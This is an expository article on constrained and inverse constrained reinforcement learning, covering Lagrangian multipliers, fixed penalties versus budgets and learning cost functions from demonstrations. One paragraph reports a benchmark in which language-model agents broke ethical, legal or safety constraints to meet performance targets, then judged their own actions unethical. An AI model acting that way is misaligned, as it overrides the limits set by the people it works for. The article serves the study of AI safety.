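# Learning the cost of constraint violation for safe reinforcement learning

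## Constrained reinforcement learning and its assumption of a known cost

Constrained reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that trains a program to do well at a task while keeping some measure of harm below a limit. It grew out of ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to improve a numerical score. Researchers use the constrained version when mistakes could hurt people or break things, as with cars and robots, and more recently for language models that might produce harmful text. Most of its algorithms assume that somebody has already written a formula for what counts as harm.

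### Rewards, costs and budgets

In reinforcement learning, the program that learns is called the agent. At each step it observes a state (for a car, its own speed and position and those of the vehicles around it) and takes an action, such as braking or steering left. The environment then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend on the old state and the action, and the agent receives a number called the reward. The agent chooses actions using a policy, which assigns a probability to each available action in every state. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected cumulative reward, where the expectation accounts for chance in both the environment and the choice of action. Later rewards usually count for less. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ, so at γ = 0.99 a reward 100 steps ahead keeps about 37 per cent of its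 weight. This set-up is called a Markov decision process.

A constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, adds a second number. Besides the reward r, each state and action carries a cost c, which is above zero where the agent violates or risks violating a constraint. The problem becomes:

maximise E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)] subject to E[Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ d

The left-hand expression is a policy's expected cumulative reward, R, and the right-hand expression is its expected cumulative cost, C. The limit d is the budget, which a person chooses.

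Ray, Achiam and Amodei's *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* introduced Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks that OpenAI released in 2019. The robot incurs a cost of 1 for every time step in which it does something unsafe, such as entering a marked danger zone, and 0 otherwise. An episode lasts 1,000 steps and the budget for the undiscounted total cost is 25, so a robot that spends 2.5 per cent of its time in violation satisfies the constraint.

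That is a soft constraint. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) calls a constraint hard when the budget equals the lowest cost any behaviour could incur, which is usually zero, and soft when the budget is higher. A soft constraint limits the average cost, so it allows bad episodes if good ones offset them. For example, nine episodes with no cost and one with a cost of 250 average exactly 25. A budget of zero allows no violations, because costs are never negative and so nothing can offset a violation. The cost function then reduces to a list of forbidden state-action pairs, as *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out. The size of a nonzero cost no longer matters.

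A constraint can be stricter than a limit on an average. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) distinguishes seven formulations, some of which require the limit to hold with probability one over every episode or at every step. These stricter formulations usually give more safety and less reward. Limiting the expected total cost remains among the most popular formulations, partly because cost then has the same mathematical form as reward, which allows a simple training method.

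### The Lagrangian method

OpenAI's announcement of *Safety Gym* (2019) explains constrained reinforcement learning with the example of a self-driving car that earns money for every trip and pays a fine for every collision. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the designer fixes the fine before training. If trips pay well enough, the most profitable policy may be to drive recklessly and pay the fines. In constrained reinforcement learning, the designer instead chooses an acceptable collision rate. If the car exceeds that rate during training, the fine rises until reckless driving is no longer profitable.

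The adjustable fine is the Lagrange multiplier, λ. The method replaces the constrained problem with a search for the policy that maximises, and the λ ≥ 0 that minimises, the quantity

R − λ(C − d)

Training alternates between the two. The agent first gathers experience with its current policy, which gives an estimate of its average cost. The algorithm then improves the policy exactly as it would in an ordinary problem, except that the reward for each step is now r − λc. Next it moves the multiplier by a small step α in proportion to the overspend:

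new λ = max(0, λ + α(C − d))

Suppose the budget is 25, the average cost is 60 and α is 0.01. Then λ rises by 0.35, which increases the penalty per unit of cost in the next round. If the average cost later drops to 20, λ falls by 0.05. λ settles when the average cost equals the budget, or at zero if the agent would stay within the budget without a penalty. With a hard constraint, the average cost can never be below the budget, so λ can rise but not fall.

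Much of the method's appeal comes from the middle step, where any algorithm for unconstrained problems can train on r − λc, as *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) notes. The method also has theoretical support, because the problem has no "duality gap", meaning that the best value obtainable by choosing λ equals the best value of the original constrained problem.

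The theory describes where training ends up, but training can be unsafe and unstable before then. Convergence proofs have relied on λ changing more slowly than the policy, so the agent may go through many constraint-breaking policies before the penalty takes full effect, as Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) observe in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*. The multiplier also accumulates past violations. It keeps rising while cost is above the limit, so it is still high when cost drops below. The agent then becomes overcautious, λ drifts down, and violations return. Stooke and colleagues damped these swings by making λ also respond to the current size of the violation and how fast it is changing, a technique from industrial control. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes instability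 as a widely recognised difficulty, even with a single multiplier. A high initial λ doesn't solve the problem either. According to *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), a successor to OpenAI's benchmark, it makes exploration safer but may keep the agent from completing the task.

Even so, the method does enforce cost limits. Ray and colleagues combined it with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, and ran it on all 18 constrained Safety Gym tasks. On average, it reduced cost above the limit to 2.6 per cent of that incurred by unconstrained PPO, but earned only 24 per cent of unconstrained PPO's reward.

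### Inferring a reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function that would explain observed behaviour, whereas the methods described so far take the reward and the cost as given and look for behaviour. In an example from *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), an expert supplies routes through a city, and the learner looks for a reward under which those routes are the best choices. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem in 2000 both to model how people and animals learn and to supply a reward for training an artificial agent. More than one reward can explain the same behaviour. Doubling every reward doesn't change the best route, and a reward of zero everywhere makes all routes equally good, including the expert's. IRL algorithms therefore need some further principle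 for choosing among the rewards that fit.

### Hazards that carry no cost

The Lagrangian method accounts for harm only through the cost function c. If c assigns zero to a hazard, then λc is also zero, however large λ becomes, and the constraint gives the agent no additional reason to avoid that hazard. In one Safety Gym navigation task, for example, the robot must reach a goal while avoiding danger zones, and there is also a fragile vase in the scene. The cost function assigns zero to hitting the vase, so a robot that smashed it on every run but stayed out of the zones would have a perfect safety record. OpenAI omitted this cost on purpose, but the designer of a real system could easily make the same omission by accident. Ray and colleagues argue for keeping safety costs separate from the reward, but they accept that somebody must still specify the costs and that mistakes in them could produce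 unsafe agents.

Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, note that the reward for a self-driving car can be as simple as the time it takes to reach its destination. A cost that covers aggressive lane changes and risky overtakes is harder to write as a formula.

One option is to assign a cost only to accidents. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Kooij and Spaan, 2026) does roughly this in a traffic simulator. The car incurs a cost of 10 when it collides, leaves the road, drives on the wrong side or strays from its route, and zero at all other times. If it changes lanes with half a metre to spare and the driver behind has to brake hard, the cost is zero. The manoeuvre still counts indirectly, because cumulative cost includes any crashes that follow from it, and an agent that crashes often enough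 in training can learn that tight gaps are dangerous. But cumulative cost doesn't include the other driver's emergency stop or the passengers' alarm.

The cost could instead apply to the gap itself, equalling 1 whenever the car moves in with less than g metres to the vehicle behind and 0 otherwise. Someone would then have to choose g, and Liu and colleagues use a highway merge to show why no single value works. A short gap is acceptable in good weather with dense, slow traffic, but the gap has to be longer in bad weather with a few fast cars. The right g therefore depends on speed, traffic and weather, and presumably also on whether the vehicle behind is closing in or dropping back.

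Traffic engineers use a measure that takes some of this into account, the time to collision, which is the number of seconds until two vehicles meet if neither changes course. Li, Kooij and Spaan tried it as a cost. Learning was faster at first, but the final policy was worse than with the plain accident cost, possibly because such measures capture only certain kinds of near-collision. They also tried assigning a higher cost to collisions than to lesser offences. The car learned to drive off the road, since that had a lower cost than a collision and was easier than learning to avoid one. They report these trials in a few sentences and without figures, so they are weak evidence about which cost is best, but they do show that reasonable-looking formulas can fail in ways that are hard to foresee. The plain accident cost worked best, though only in a simulator, where a car can crash thousands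 of times.

Part of the difficulty is that real safety requirements can be subjective, as Li, Ruan and Geng (2026) point out in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*. They give uncomfortable manoeuvres as an example of an outcome that is hard to quantify. They treat both the cost function and the budget as unknown, whereas Chirra and colleagues suppose that the budget is usually available and only the cost function is missing. That is plausible for the costs Chirra and colleagues use, which are all 0 or 1, because the budget then limits how often the agent may be in an unsafe state, and a regulator or a company could set that limit in advance. When costs vary by degree, a budget means little until someone has fixed the scale used to measure them.

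### Three separate questions

"Safe reinforcement learning" covers at least three questions: what the constraint is, how an agent can obey it once it is known, and how the agent can avoid violations while it is still learning. A good answer to one may not answer the others. In the lane-change example, the three tasks are to specify which lane changes are unsafe, train a car that seldom makes them, and keep unsafe changes rare during training.

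The driving experiments of Li, Kooij and Spaan show that obedience and safe learning do not always occur together. They compared their own algorithm, COX-Q, with an earlier one, CAL, using the same cost function and a near-zero budget. They counted collisions and departures from the road during training, and then collisions in 2,000 test runs per scenario.

| Scenario | Unsafe events in training, CAL | Unsafe events in training, COX-Q | Test collisions, CAL | Test collisions, COX-Q |
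|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtaking | 1,544 | 1,665 | 186 | 99 |
| Intersection | 739 | 1,123 | 23 | 12 |
| T-junction | 1,675 | 1,794 | 36 | 21 |

In all three scenarios, CAL had fewer accidents during training and COX-Q had fewer afterwards, so a claim that one is safer needs to specify which period it covers. Each algorithm had only one training run, so the exact differences are not very reliable. These numbers also don't measure whether the cost function was the right one. A car that forced other drivers to brake throughout the test would score as well as one that didn't, as long as nobody crashed.

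Wachi and colleagues classify algorithms by the same distinction. Some aim for a policy that is safe once training has converged, and only encourage safety before then. Others try to guarantee safety during training as well, typically with constraints that apply at every step. Lagrangian methods are in the first group. *Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance* (2026) points out that, in automated lane changing, constrained optimisation can reduce the long-run cost without preventing individual dangerous actions early on, before the agent has reliable estimates of what is dangerous.

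Learning what the constraint is can also conflict with avoiding violations. Ray and colleagues observe that standard algorithms which neither store past experience nor model the environment must keep having unsafe experiences to learn from them. Learning the cost function can likewise require unsafe behaviour. In the method of Chirra and colleagues, an evaluator watches stretches of the agent's behaviour and labels each one safe or unsafe, so the agent must produce some of both for the cost function to be learned. A simulator can supply the unsafe stretches without hurting anyone, but it must be realistic enough for the learned cost function to hold on a real road.

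## The case for a cost separate from the reward

One response to a missing cost function is to learn it from people and keep it apart from the reward. The argument for doing so has five steps:

1. Whether an agent behaves safely depends on which constraints apply to it.
2. The reward for the task does not contain those constraints.
3. Designers cannot list all of them by hand.
4. The agent's trainers must therefore learn the constraints from some kind of evidence, such as human behaviour or human judgements.
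5. They should learn them as constraints, with a cost function and a budget, and leave the reward as it is.

Steps 1 to 4 are about what information the agent lacks, and step 5 is about the form in which to supply it. Anyone who would rather learn a single reward has to reject step 5.

### Why the task reward is not enough

The same behaviour can be safe under one set of constraints and unsafe under another. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, trained simulated video-game characters to reach a goal in an arena that contains lava. A route across the lava is acceptable if the only constraint is a speed limit, but not if the character has to stay off lava. Some constraints also require action, so an agent cannot be sure of complying by doing as little as possible. For example, the character also had to keep a marker in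 view 90 per cent of the time, and it would fail if it stood still facing away from it.

The reward for the task usually leaves such requirements out. When Roy and colleagues trained a character on the goal-reaching reward alone, it learned the task quickly but did not satisfy their five behavioural constraints. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) describes an exception, a simulated satellite that can crash or drift out of radio range. If the satellite earns a reward only for settling at one stable point, a crash forfeits that reward, so the best policy avoids crashing even without a penalty. But if a designer instead rewarded the satellite for being near the right altitude at any speed, it would also earn reward on some trajectories that end in failure, and the task reward alone would no longer ensure safety.

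Designers could still write the constraints into the reward. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) observes only that most problems are easiest to specify with several objectives. Step 2 is therefore a claim about the rewards designers actually write, and it is usually true of them.

Whether designers can list all the constraints depends on the setting. A game studio decides what its characters may do, and Roy and colleagues wrote all five constraints by hand. A car on a public road has to satisfy other people, who may object to a manoeuvre that no designer thought of. Better algorithms for enforcing constraints don't identify the ones that designers missed. Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues developed a method that enforces a constraint at every moment and not just on average. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, praised it in the Alignment Newsletter but added that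 "this is all assuming a specification for the constraint to satisfy".

Even if the list is bound to be incomplete, step 4 does not strictly follow. An incomplete list makes learning the constraints attractive, but there are other options. Designers could extend the list after each failure, a person could block dangerous actions, or the agent could stay close to behaviour already known to be safe.

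### Knowing a constraint and obeying it

An agent with no information about a constraint can comply only by luck, as the satellite does when its reward happens to favour safe orbits. Reliable compliance requires some knowledge of the constraint, or a safeguard built by someone who has that knowledge, but knowledge alone is not enough. In the Safety Gym experiments, Ray and colleagues gave every constrained algorithm the exact cost function. Constrained Policy Optimization, which calculates a new penalty at every update, finished with 59 per cent of the excess cost of unconstrained PPO. The Lagrangian version of PPO, which differed only in how it used that function, finished with under 3 per cent.

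Part of the difficulty lies in the multiplier λ. For a fixed policy whose average cost c is known exactly, the multiplier has to minimise λ(d − c), where d is the budget. This expression is linear in λ, so the solution is zero when the cost is below the budget and the largest permitted value when it is above. The penalty therefore jumps between these two values as the cost crosses the budget. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that this happens even without error in the cost estimates, and proposes adding a quadratic term to make the multiplier respond smoothly.

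An agent may also be unable to satisfy a constraint that it knows. Roy and colleagues demonstrated this by requiring a character never to touch the ground. The multiplier grew without limit and the policy updates kept getting larger. Performance collapsed and did not recover when they replaced the impossible constraint with a feasible one. They prevented the collapse by rescaling the multipliers so that the multipliers and the reward weight always add up to 1.

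Language models show a similar gap, although their constraints are stated in words rather than as a cost function. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) tested 12 models in 40 simulated work scenarios. In each, the model had a performance target that it could reach by breaking an ethical, legal or safety constraint. When the researchers later asked the models to assess their own actions, the models often rated them as unethical. This suggests that the models had the relevant knowledge and broke the constraints anyway, although a judgement made afterwards doesn't prove that the constraints played any part in their reasoning at the time.

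### Separate specifications for the task and for safety

Ray and colleagues base their case for separating the cost from the reward on ordinary safety engineering. Engineers make a system safe by identifying hazards, the circumstances that lead to harm, and restricting the system to avoid them. A constraint has the same form as such a restriction, whereas in standard reinforcement learning the designer has to turn the restriction into a penalty and choose its size relative to the reward.

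They see two problems with a fixed penalty. First, the designer cannot work out before training which penalty will produce the desired level of safety. If it is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing useful. Second, a fixed penalty does not account for safety during training, even when the final policy is safe. The first problem is a strong reason to state a budget. The second is a weaker reason, because a budget helps during training only if the algorithm keeps to it throughout, and Lagrangian methods do not guarantee that.

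A budget also marks the point at which the agent is safe enough. Ray and colleagues observe that most safety requirements have such a point, beyond which lowering the cost makes no useful difference. A fixed penalty keeps rewarding the agent for reducing cost after the requirement is satisfied, and the agent may give up useful work to do so.

Shah interpreted the Safety Gym proposal in much the same way. Putting constraints into the reward is difficult because the designer has to tune how heavily violations count against it, and stating the constraints separately avoids that tuning.

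Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, add an argument about accountability, which they apply to deep learning in general. Other people can check whether a trained model meets a stated limit, and they will notice if someone relaxes it. Lowering a penalty also relaxes the requirement, but it looks like routine tuning. If a company requires a language model never to produce unsafe responses but trains it with a fixed penalty, the model may produce a few unsafe ones in exchange for a little more helpfulness, a trade that nobody explicitly agreed to.

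The argument applies only to non-negotiable requirements. Ramirez and colleagues accept that a penalty may be better for a preference with no clear threshold, where a constraint would impose a sharper cutoff than the problem justifies. This matters for learned costs because people's judgements about driving, for example, may mix firm prohibitions with preferences about comfort, and Step 5 is more convincing for the prohibitions.

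### Setting the weights by hand

Roy and colleagues measured how quickly hand-tuning becomes impractical. They subtracted a penalty from the reward whenever the character broke a requirement, and tried seven sizes for each penalty, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward. The first requirement was to look at the marker 90 per cent of the time. They then added staying off the lava and, finally, not running out of energy, each 99 per cent of the time. Training an agent for every combination of penalties took 7 runs with one requirement, 49 with two and 343 with three. Each run lasted three million steps and was followed by 1,000 test episodes.

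With one requirement, all seven penalties produced an agent that satisfied it, and many of those agents also reached the goal well. With two requirements, only 2 of the 49 agents satisfied both and performed well. With three, none of the 343 did. Much of the drop at two requirements came from the lava, which interferes with reaching the goal far more than looking at a marker does. The number of requirements therefore matters less than how strongly they conflict with the task and with each other.

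Suitable penalties may exist even though all 343 runs failed. Seven values per penalty is a coarse grid, and a finer one might have included a combination that works. A finer grid would have needed many more runs, since ten values for each of three penalties means 1,000.

The constrained version had difficulties too. When Roy and colleagues gave a Lagrangian agent all five of their constraints at once, it obeyed them but failed the task completely. It had settled into a trivial behaviour that it could not leave without temporarily breaking constraints. They solved this by adding a constraint that the character reach its goal in 99 per cent of episodes, and the agent then satisfied all the constraints. This worked best when the multiplier on the success constraint could also raise the weight on the ordinary reward.

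The comparison is slightly uneven because the five-constraint agents trained for ten million steps and the hand-weighted ones for three million. It still favours constraints, since the designers could state each requirement as a percentage of time instead of searching for penalties. They had to redesign the algorithm, but the same design later worked with four constraints on a much larger map, after up to 50 million training steps.

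Ramirez and colleagues found the same pattern outside reinforcement learning. They trained a classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70 per cent, and tried 20 fixed penalties spread over six orders of magnitude. None brought the average to within one percentage point of the target. The 14 smallest left it at 54 per cent or lower, and the six largest raised it to 75 per cent or higher. When they used the same 20 values as step sizes for the multiplier in the Lagrangian method, 15 of them reached the target. They acknowledge that a finer search might have found a suitable penalty. But a rough choice matters less for the step size than for the penalty, because the step size mainly affects how quickly training reaches the target, while the penalty determines where training ends up.

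### When no fixed penalty works

For some problems, tuning cannot find the right penalty. Suppose an agent chooses between a risky act with reward 10 and cost 1 and a safe act with reward 4 and cost 0, and the budget is 0.3. If the agent takes the risky act with probability p, its expected reward is 4 + 6p and its expected cost is p. The best policy within the budget therefore has p = 0.3 and an expected reward of 5.8.

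Suppose a fixed penalty λ per unit of cost replaces the budget. The risky act is then worth 10 − λ, and the safe act is still worth 4. If λ is below 6, the agent always takes the risk and exceeds the budget. If λ is above 6, it always plays safe and earns 1.8 less than it could have within the budget. If λ is exactly 6, the two acts are worth the same, so the agent has no reason to take the risk 30 per cent of the time rather than at any other rate.

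This appears to contradict the theorem that supports the Lagrangian method. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues proved in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) that the best choice of λ gives exactly the value of the original constrained problem. The theorem requires that rewards and costs are bounded and that some policy keeps its costs strictly below their limits. The example meets both conditions, since always playing safe has a cost of 0 and the budget is 0.3.

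The theorem does hold here. With this budget, the Lagrangian method works with the quantity R − λ(C − 0.3). The highest value that any policy can achieve is

10 − 0.7λ when λ is at most 6, by always taking the risk

4 + 0.3λ when λ is at least 6, by always playing safe

The first expression falls as λ increases and the second rises, so the lowest point is at λ = 6, where both equal 5.8. The best policy within the budget also has a reward of 5.8, so there is no gap. But the theorem concerns the value, not the policy. At λ = 6 every policy scores 5.8 on this quantity, including the one that always takes the risk, whose cost is more than three times the budget.

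In their proof, Paternain and colleagues use the fact that for any two policies there is a third whose reward and cost lie between theirs in any chosen proportion. A graph of the best achievable reward against the budget therefore never bends upwards. In the example it is a straight line from 4 at a budget of 0 to 10 at a budget of 1, with a slope of 6. A fixed penalty of 6 produces the tie because every point on the line then scores the same, while any other penalty favours one of the two ends.

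The theorem can fail without mixing. An agent that had to commit to one act could earn at most 4 within the budget, while the Lagrangian value would still be 5.8. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives a counterexample showing that the guarantee can also fail when the environment's probabilities are uncertain and the constraint has to hold in the worst case.

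The four researchers who proved the zero-gap theorem later showed its limits in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021). For some constrained problems, no fixed weighting of the rewards has the same set of best policies as the original problem. In their example, an agent must spend at least a third of its time at each of two sites, and as much of the rest as possible at a base. From the base it has to go to one of the sites, and from a site it can either stay or return to the base. The best policy chooses between the two available moves with equal probability at every step, so the agent spends a third of its time at each of the three places.

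Suppose each step at the base earns 1 and each step at a site earns that site's weight. If both weights are below 1, the agent returns to the base whenever it can and spends half its time there, so it cannot spend a third of its time at each site. If one site's weight is above 1 and higher than the other's, the agent stays at that site for good. If both weights equal 1, every policy earns the same, so maximizing the reward does not favor the best policy over any other.

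Such ties are probably common. A constrained problem often has only random solutions, but the weighted problem is unconstrained, so it always has at least one best policy that involves no randomness. In those cases, the weighted problem must have several best policies, some of which are wrong for the constrained problem.

An adjustable multiplier does not settle on the right policy either. In the 30 per cent example, λ rises by 0.7 times the step size after each round of risky acts and falls by 0.3 times the step size after each round of safe ones. It hovers around 6, and the agent takes the risk in about three rounds out of ten. The average is right, but whenever training stops, the agent is left with a policy that always takes the risk or never does.

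Calvo-Fullana and colleagues solve this by continuing to update the multipliers after training. The agent learns a policy that takes both the state and the current multipliers as input. When the agent neglects a requirement, the multiplier for that requirement grows until the agent switches to behaviour that makes up the shortfall. They proved that the long-run averages then satisfy every requirement with probability one, and that the reward falls short of the best possible by at most an amount proportional to the step size. In a test with four regions to monitor, all 100 runs met the requirements. But the agent complies by alternating between periods of different behaviour, which is fine for dividing time among sites but much less acceptable if some of those periods are dangerous.

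The problem is milder in algorithms that use entropy regularisation, a common technique that gives the agent a bonus for some randomness in its choices. If that bonus has a weight of 1 in the 30 per cent example, a fixed penalty of about 6.85 makes the agent take the risk 30 per cent of the time. The designer would still have to find that penalty, which depends on the rewards, the budget and the weight of the bonus.

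### Why hard constraints are different

If the budget in the example is zero, the best policy always plays safe, and any penalty above 6 produces it, so the designer no longer has to find a single exact value. This is because a zero budget forbids every act that carries a cost, which leaves an ordinary problem with fewer acts to choose from.

Massiani and colleagues proved a more general version for systems that have no random disturbances and in which an agent that can no longer avoid failure will fail within some maximum time. In such systems, any penalty above some finite size makes every optimal policy safe whenever safety is possible, and these policies earn as much reward as any safe policy can. The zero-gap theorem does not cover this case, because no policy can stay strictly below a budget of zero.

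The required penalty can be very large. In the version of the satellite task that rewards being near the right altitude at any speed, the reward is at most 1 per step, and Massiani and colleagues needed a penalty of 111. The required penalty also grows exponentially with the delay between failure becoming unavoidable and the failure itself. With a discount factor of 0.9, a failure 50 steps ahead has about half a per cent of its full weight, so the penalty has to be almost 200 times larger to have the same effect. In practice, very large penalties can prevent an agent from exploring properly. The proof assumes exact calculations, so it does not extend to values approximated by a neural network. And if random disturbances mean that no policy is completely safe, the designer has to allow some risk, which brings back the difficulty with mixing.

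The formal argument for a separate cost therefore applies only to soft constraints. For a hard constraint, a reward with a large enough penalty can in principle produce the same behaviour as a separate cost, so separating the two needs another justification, such as accountability or ease of learning.

### Learning a separate cost

All these experiments and proofs use costs that were specified in advance. They give good reasons not to merge a known cost into the reward at a fixed weight, but they do not show that an unknown cost is easier to learn when it is kept separate.

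Critics of constrained reinforcement learning argue that a badly written cost can make an agent unsafe just as a badly written reward can, so constraints merely move the problem. Ray and colleagues reply that constraints are compatible with learning from people, since any technique that learns a reward from human data can also learn a cost. But this gives no reason to prefer a separate cost, because the same technique could instead learn a single reward that combines the two.

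They justify that preference by conjecturing that constraints make safety requirements easier to learn and to transfer between tasks, and that agents satisfy those requirements more robustly. They argue that dividing a specification into things to do and things not to do lets the learner search a smaller and more useful set of possibilities. They also expect a learned cost to be more likely than a learned reward to remain useful when the task changes. For example, a reward for assembling one product may provide little information about how to assemble another, but a cost for striking a human is relevant whatever the robot is building.

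They did not test either conjecture on learned costs. The example of striking a human favours their view, because that prohibition hardly depends on the task. But a safe gap for changing lanes depends on speed, traffic and weather, so a cost learned on one road could easily be wrong on another.

The evidence also has to distinguish what to do from what not to do. A recording of a careful driver does not label them separately. If the driver never uses a certain lane, the lane may be forbidden or just slower. Someone who already knows the reward can sometimes tell which. If the lane would have been faster and the driver still avoided it, a constraint is a plausible explanation.

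## Inferring costs from demonstrations

Inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL) generalises the reasoning about the avoided lane. If a competent expert passed up available reward, a constraint must have forbidden taking it. ICRL starts from demonstrations, which are recordings of an expert who respects the constraints, and looks for a cost function that explains them.

Malik, Anwar and colleagues illustrate the idea with a cartoon in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. An agent earns more reward the sooner it reaches a goal, and it can cross either of two bridges, the lower of which is quicker. In the real world a lion occupies the lower bridge, but the simulator has no lion, so an agent trained there on the reward alone learns to take the lower bridge. The expert knows about the lion and takes the upper one. Anyone who knows the reward can see that the expert chose the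 slower route, and can conclude that the lower bridge is off limits without knowing why.

Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, state this reasoning as a lemma. The lemma assumes that the expert's behaviour is the best the constraints permit. It compares a demonstration with an alternative that replaces the expert's next few actions at any point, then follows the best permitted behaviour from the state it reaches. If the alternative earns strictly more total reward, it must break a constraint at some step, because otherwise the expert's behaviour would not have been the best permitted.

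The lemma does not identify the step at which the violation happens. It also assumes that the expert is optimal. If the expert crosses the upper bridge out of habit, the same reasoning would lead the observer to infer a lion that doesn't exist. And the observer has to know the reward, because an expert who likes the view from the upper bridge would behave the same way. According to *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), many combinations of rewards and constraints can explain the same demonstrations, which is why ICRL algorithms generally assume that the reward is observable.

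### Maximum-likelihood constraint inference

Real experts make mistakes, so a usable method has to allow for some. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, borrowed a model from inverse reinforcement learning in which better paths are exponentially more likely but worse ones still occur. For an environment without randomness, the probability that the expert follows a path ξ is

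P(ξ | C) = exp(R(ξ)) / Z(C) if C allows ξ, and 0 if C forbids it

Here R(ξ) is the total reward along the path ξ, and C is a set of forbidden state-action pairs. Z(C) is the sum of exp(R) over every path that avoids C, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Multiplying all the rewards by a larger number describes an expert who picks the best path more reliably.

Scobee and Sastry wanted the most probable C given the demonstrations. They treated all candidate sets as equally probable beforehand, and by Bayes' rule the most probable set is then the one under which the demonstrations are most likely. For N independent demonstrations, all of which C allows, that likelihood is

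P(demonstrations | C) = exp(R(ξ₁)) × … × exp(R(ξ_N)) / Z(C)ᴺ

The numerator contains only the rewards the expert earned, so C cannot change it. The best C therefore makes Z(C) as small as possible without forbidding anything the expert did. It does this by removing the paths that an unconstrained expert would most likely have taken but this expert never took.

Suppose an expert can choose among three paths with rewards 2, 1 and 0, and takes the middle one ten times out of ten. The exponentials of the rewards are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11, so without any constraint the middle path has a probability of 2.72 / 11.11, or 0.245. Forbidding the best path reduces the sum to 3.72 and raises that probability to 0.731. The constraint therefore makes each observation about three times as likely, and all ten together about 57,000 times as likely.

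| Forbidden | Probability of the middle path | Likelihood of ten demonstrations, relative to no constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.245 | 1 |
| Path with reward 0 | 0.269 | 2.6 |
| Path with reward 2 | 0.731 | 57,000 |
| Both | 1 | 1.3 million |

If the expert never takes the best path, that is strong evidence of a constraint. Never taking the worst path is only weak evidence, because the expert had little reason to take it anyway.

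### When to stop adding constraints

Forbidding both paths still gives the highest likelihood, and the same thing happens in any environment. Each ban on behavior the expert did not demonstrate raises the likelihood by shrinking Z(C), so an unrestricted search ends up forbidding everything else, and the resulting agent can only copy the demonstrations.

Scobee and Sastry avoided this by considering only simple constraints and adding them one at a time. Each candidate forbids one state, one action or one feature of the environment. In every round, their algorithm calculates the share of expected paths that would violate each candidate, then adds the candidate with the largest share among those that no demonstration violates. Finding the best combination of constraints is computationally hard, but the first two constraints chosen this way are guaranteed to remove at least 75 per cent of the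 probability that the best possible pair would remove. With more rounds, the guaranteed figure never falls below about 63 per cent.

The algorithm stops when adding another constraint would bring the predicted paths only slightly closer to the demonstrated ones. Scobee and Sastry measured closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and chose a threshold of 0.1 for the improvement. The reduction in divergence equals the average gain in log-likelihood per demonstration, so it doesn't grow just because the expert repeats the same behaviour more often.

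With that threshold, the algorithm would not stop in time on the three paths. Forbidding the best path gains 1.09 and forbidding the worst gains another 0.31, so both bans pass the threshold. If the rewards were 6, 3 and 0, the second ban would gain only 0.05 and the algorithm would stop after the first. These wider reward gaps represent a more reliable expert, who would hardly ever take the worst path even if it were allowed. The number of constraints the method infers therefore depends on how rational it assumes the expert to be, which the ten demonstrations do not establish.

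Scobee and Sastry tested the algorithm on a 9-by-9 grid in which an agent travels from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right by the shortest permitted route. From 100 simulated demonstrations, the algorithm recovered a forbidden feature, a forbidden action and forbidden states. It missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because an agent heading right would almost never make that move. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, it matched the observed behaviour closely but inferred many constraints that did not exist.

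They also divided a floor into one-foot squares and recorded 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on it. They first learned a reward from people crossing the empty space and then inferred constraints from the detours. The algorithm detected the obstacle but marked only some of its squares, and it wrongly marked three others. Lowering the threshold would have marked the rest of the obstacle but risked more such errors.

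The method rules out any constraint that even one demonstration breaks, so someone must first remove lapses from the recordings. The constraints it infers include physical limits as well as prohibitions. In Scobee and Sastry's example of a car, no demonstration exceeds a speed of 100 km/h, the legal limit, or an acceleration of 4 m/s², the most the engine can produce, and the method infers both as constraints.

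### Learning the cost with a neural network

Going through candidates one by one requires a finite list of states and a known model of what each action does, and a walking robot has neither. Malik and colleagues therefore replaced the list with a neural network, the feasibility function ζ(s, a), which outputs a value between 0 and 1 that should be near 1 for permitted actions. The cost is c = 1 − ζ, and the feasibility of a whole path is the product of the ζ values along it.

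Their algorithm starts from a random network and repeats these steps:

1. Train a policy with the Lagrangian method to earn as much reward as possible while keeping its expected cost, under the current ζ, below a small budget. A bonus for randomness keeps the policy close to the exponential model.
2. Record paths from this policy.
3. Adjust ζ so that it rises along the expert's paths and falls along the recorded ones. Where the two groups behave alike, the adjustments cancel.
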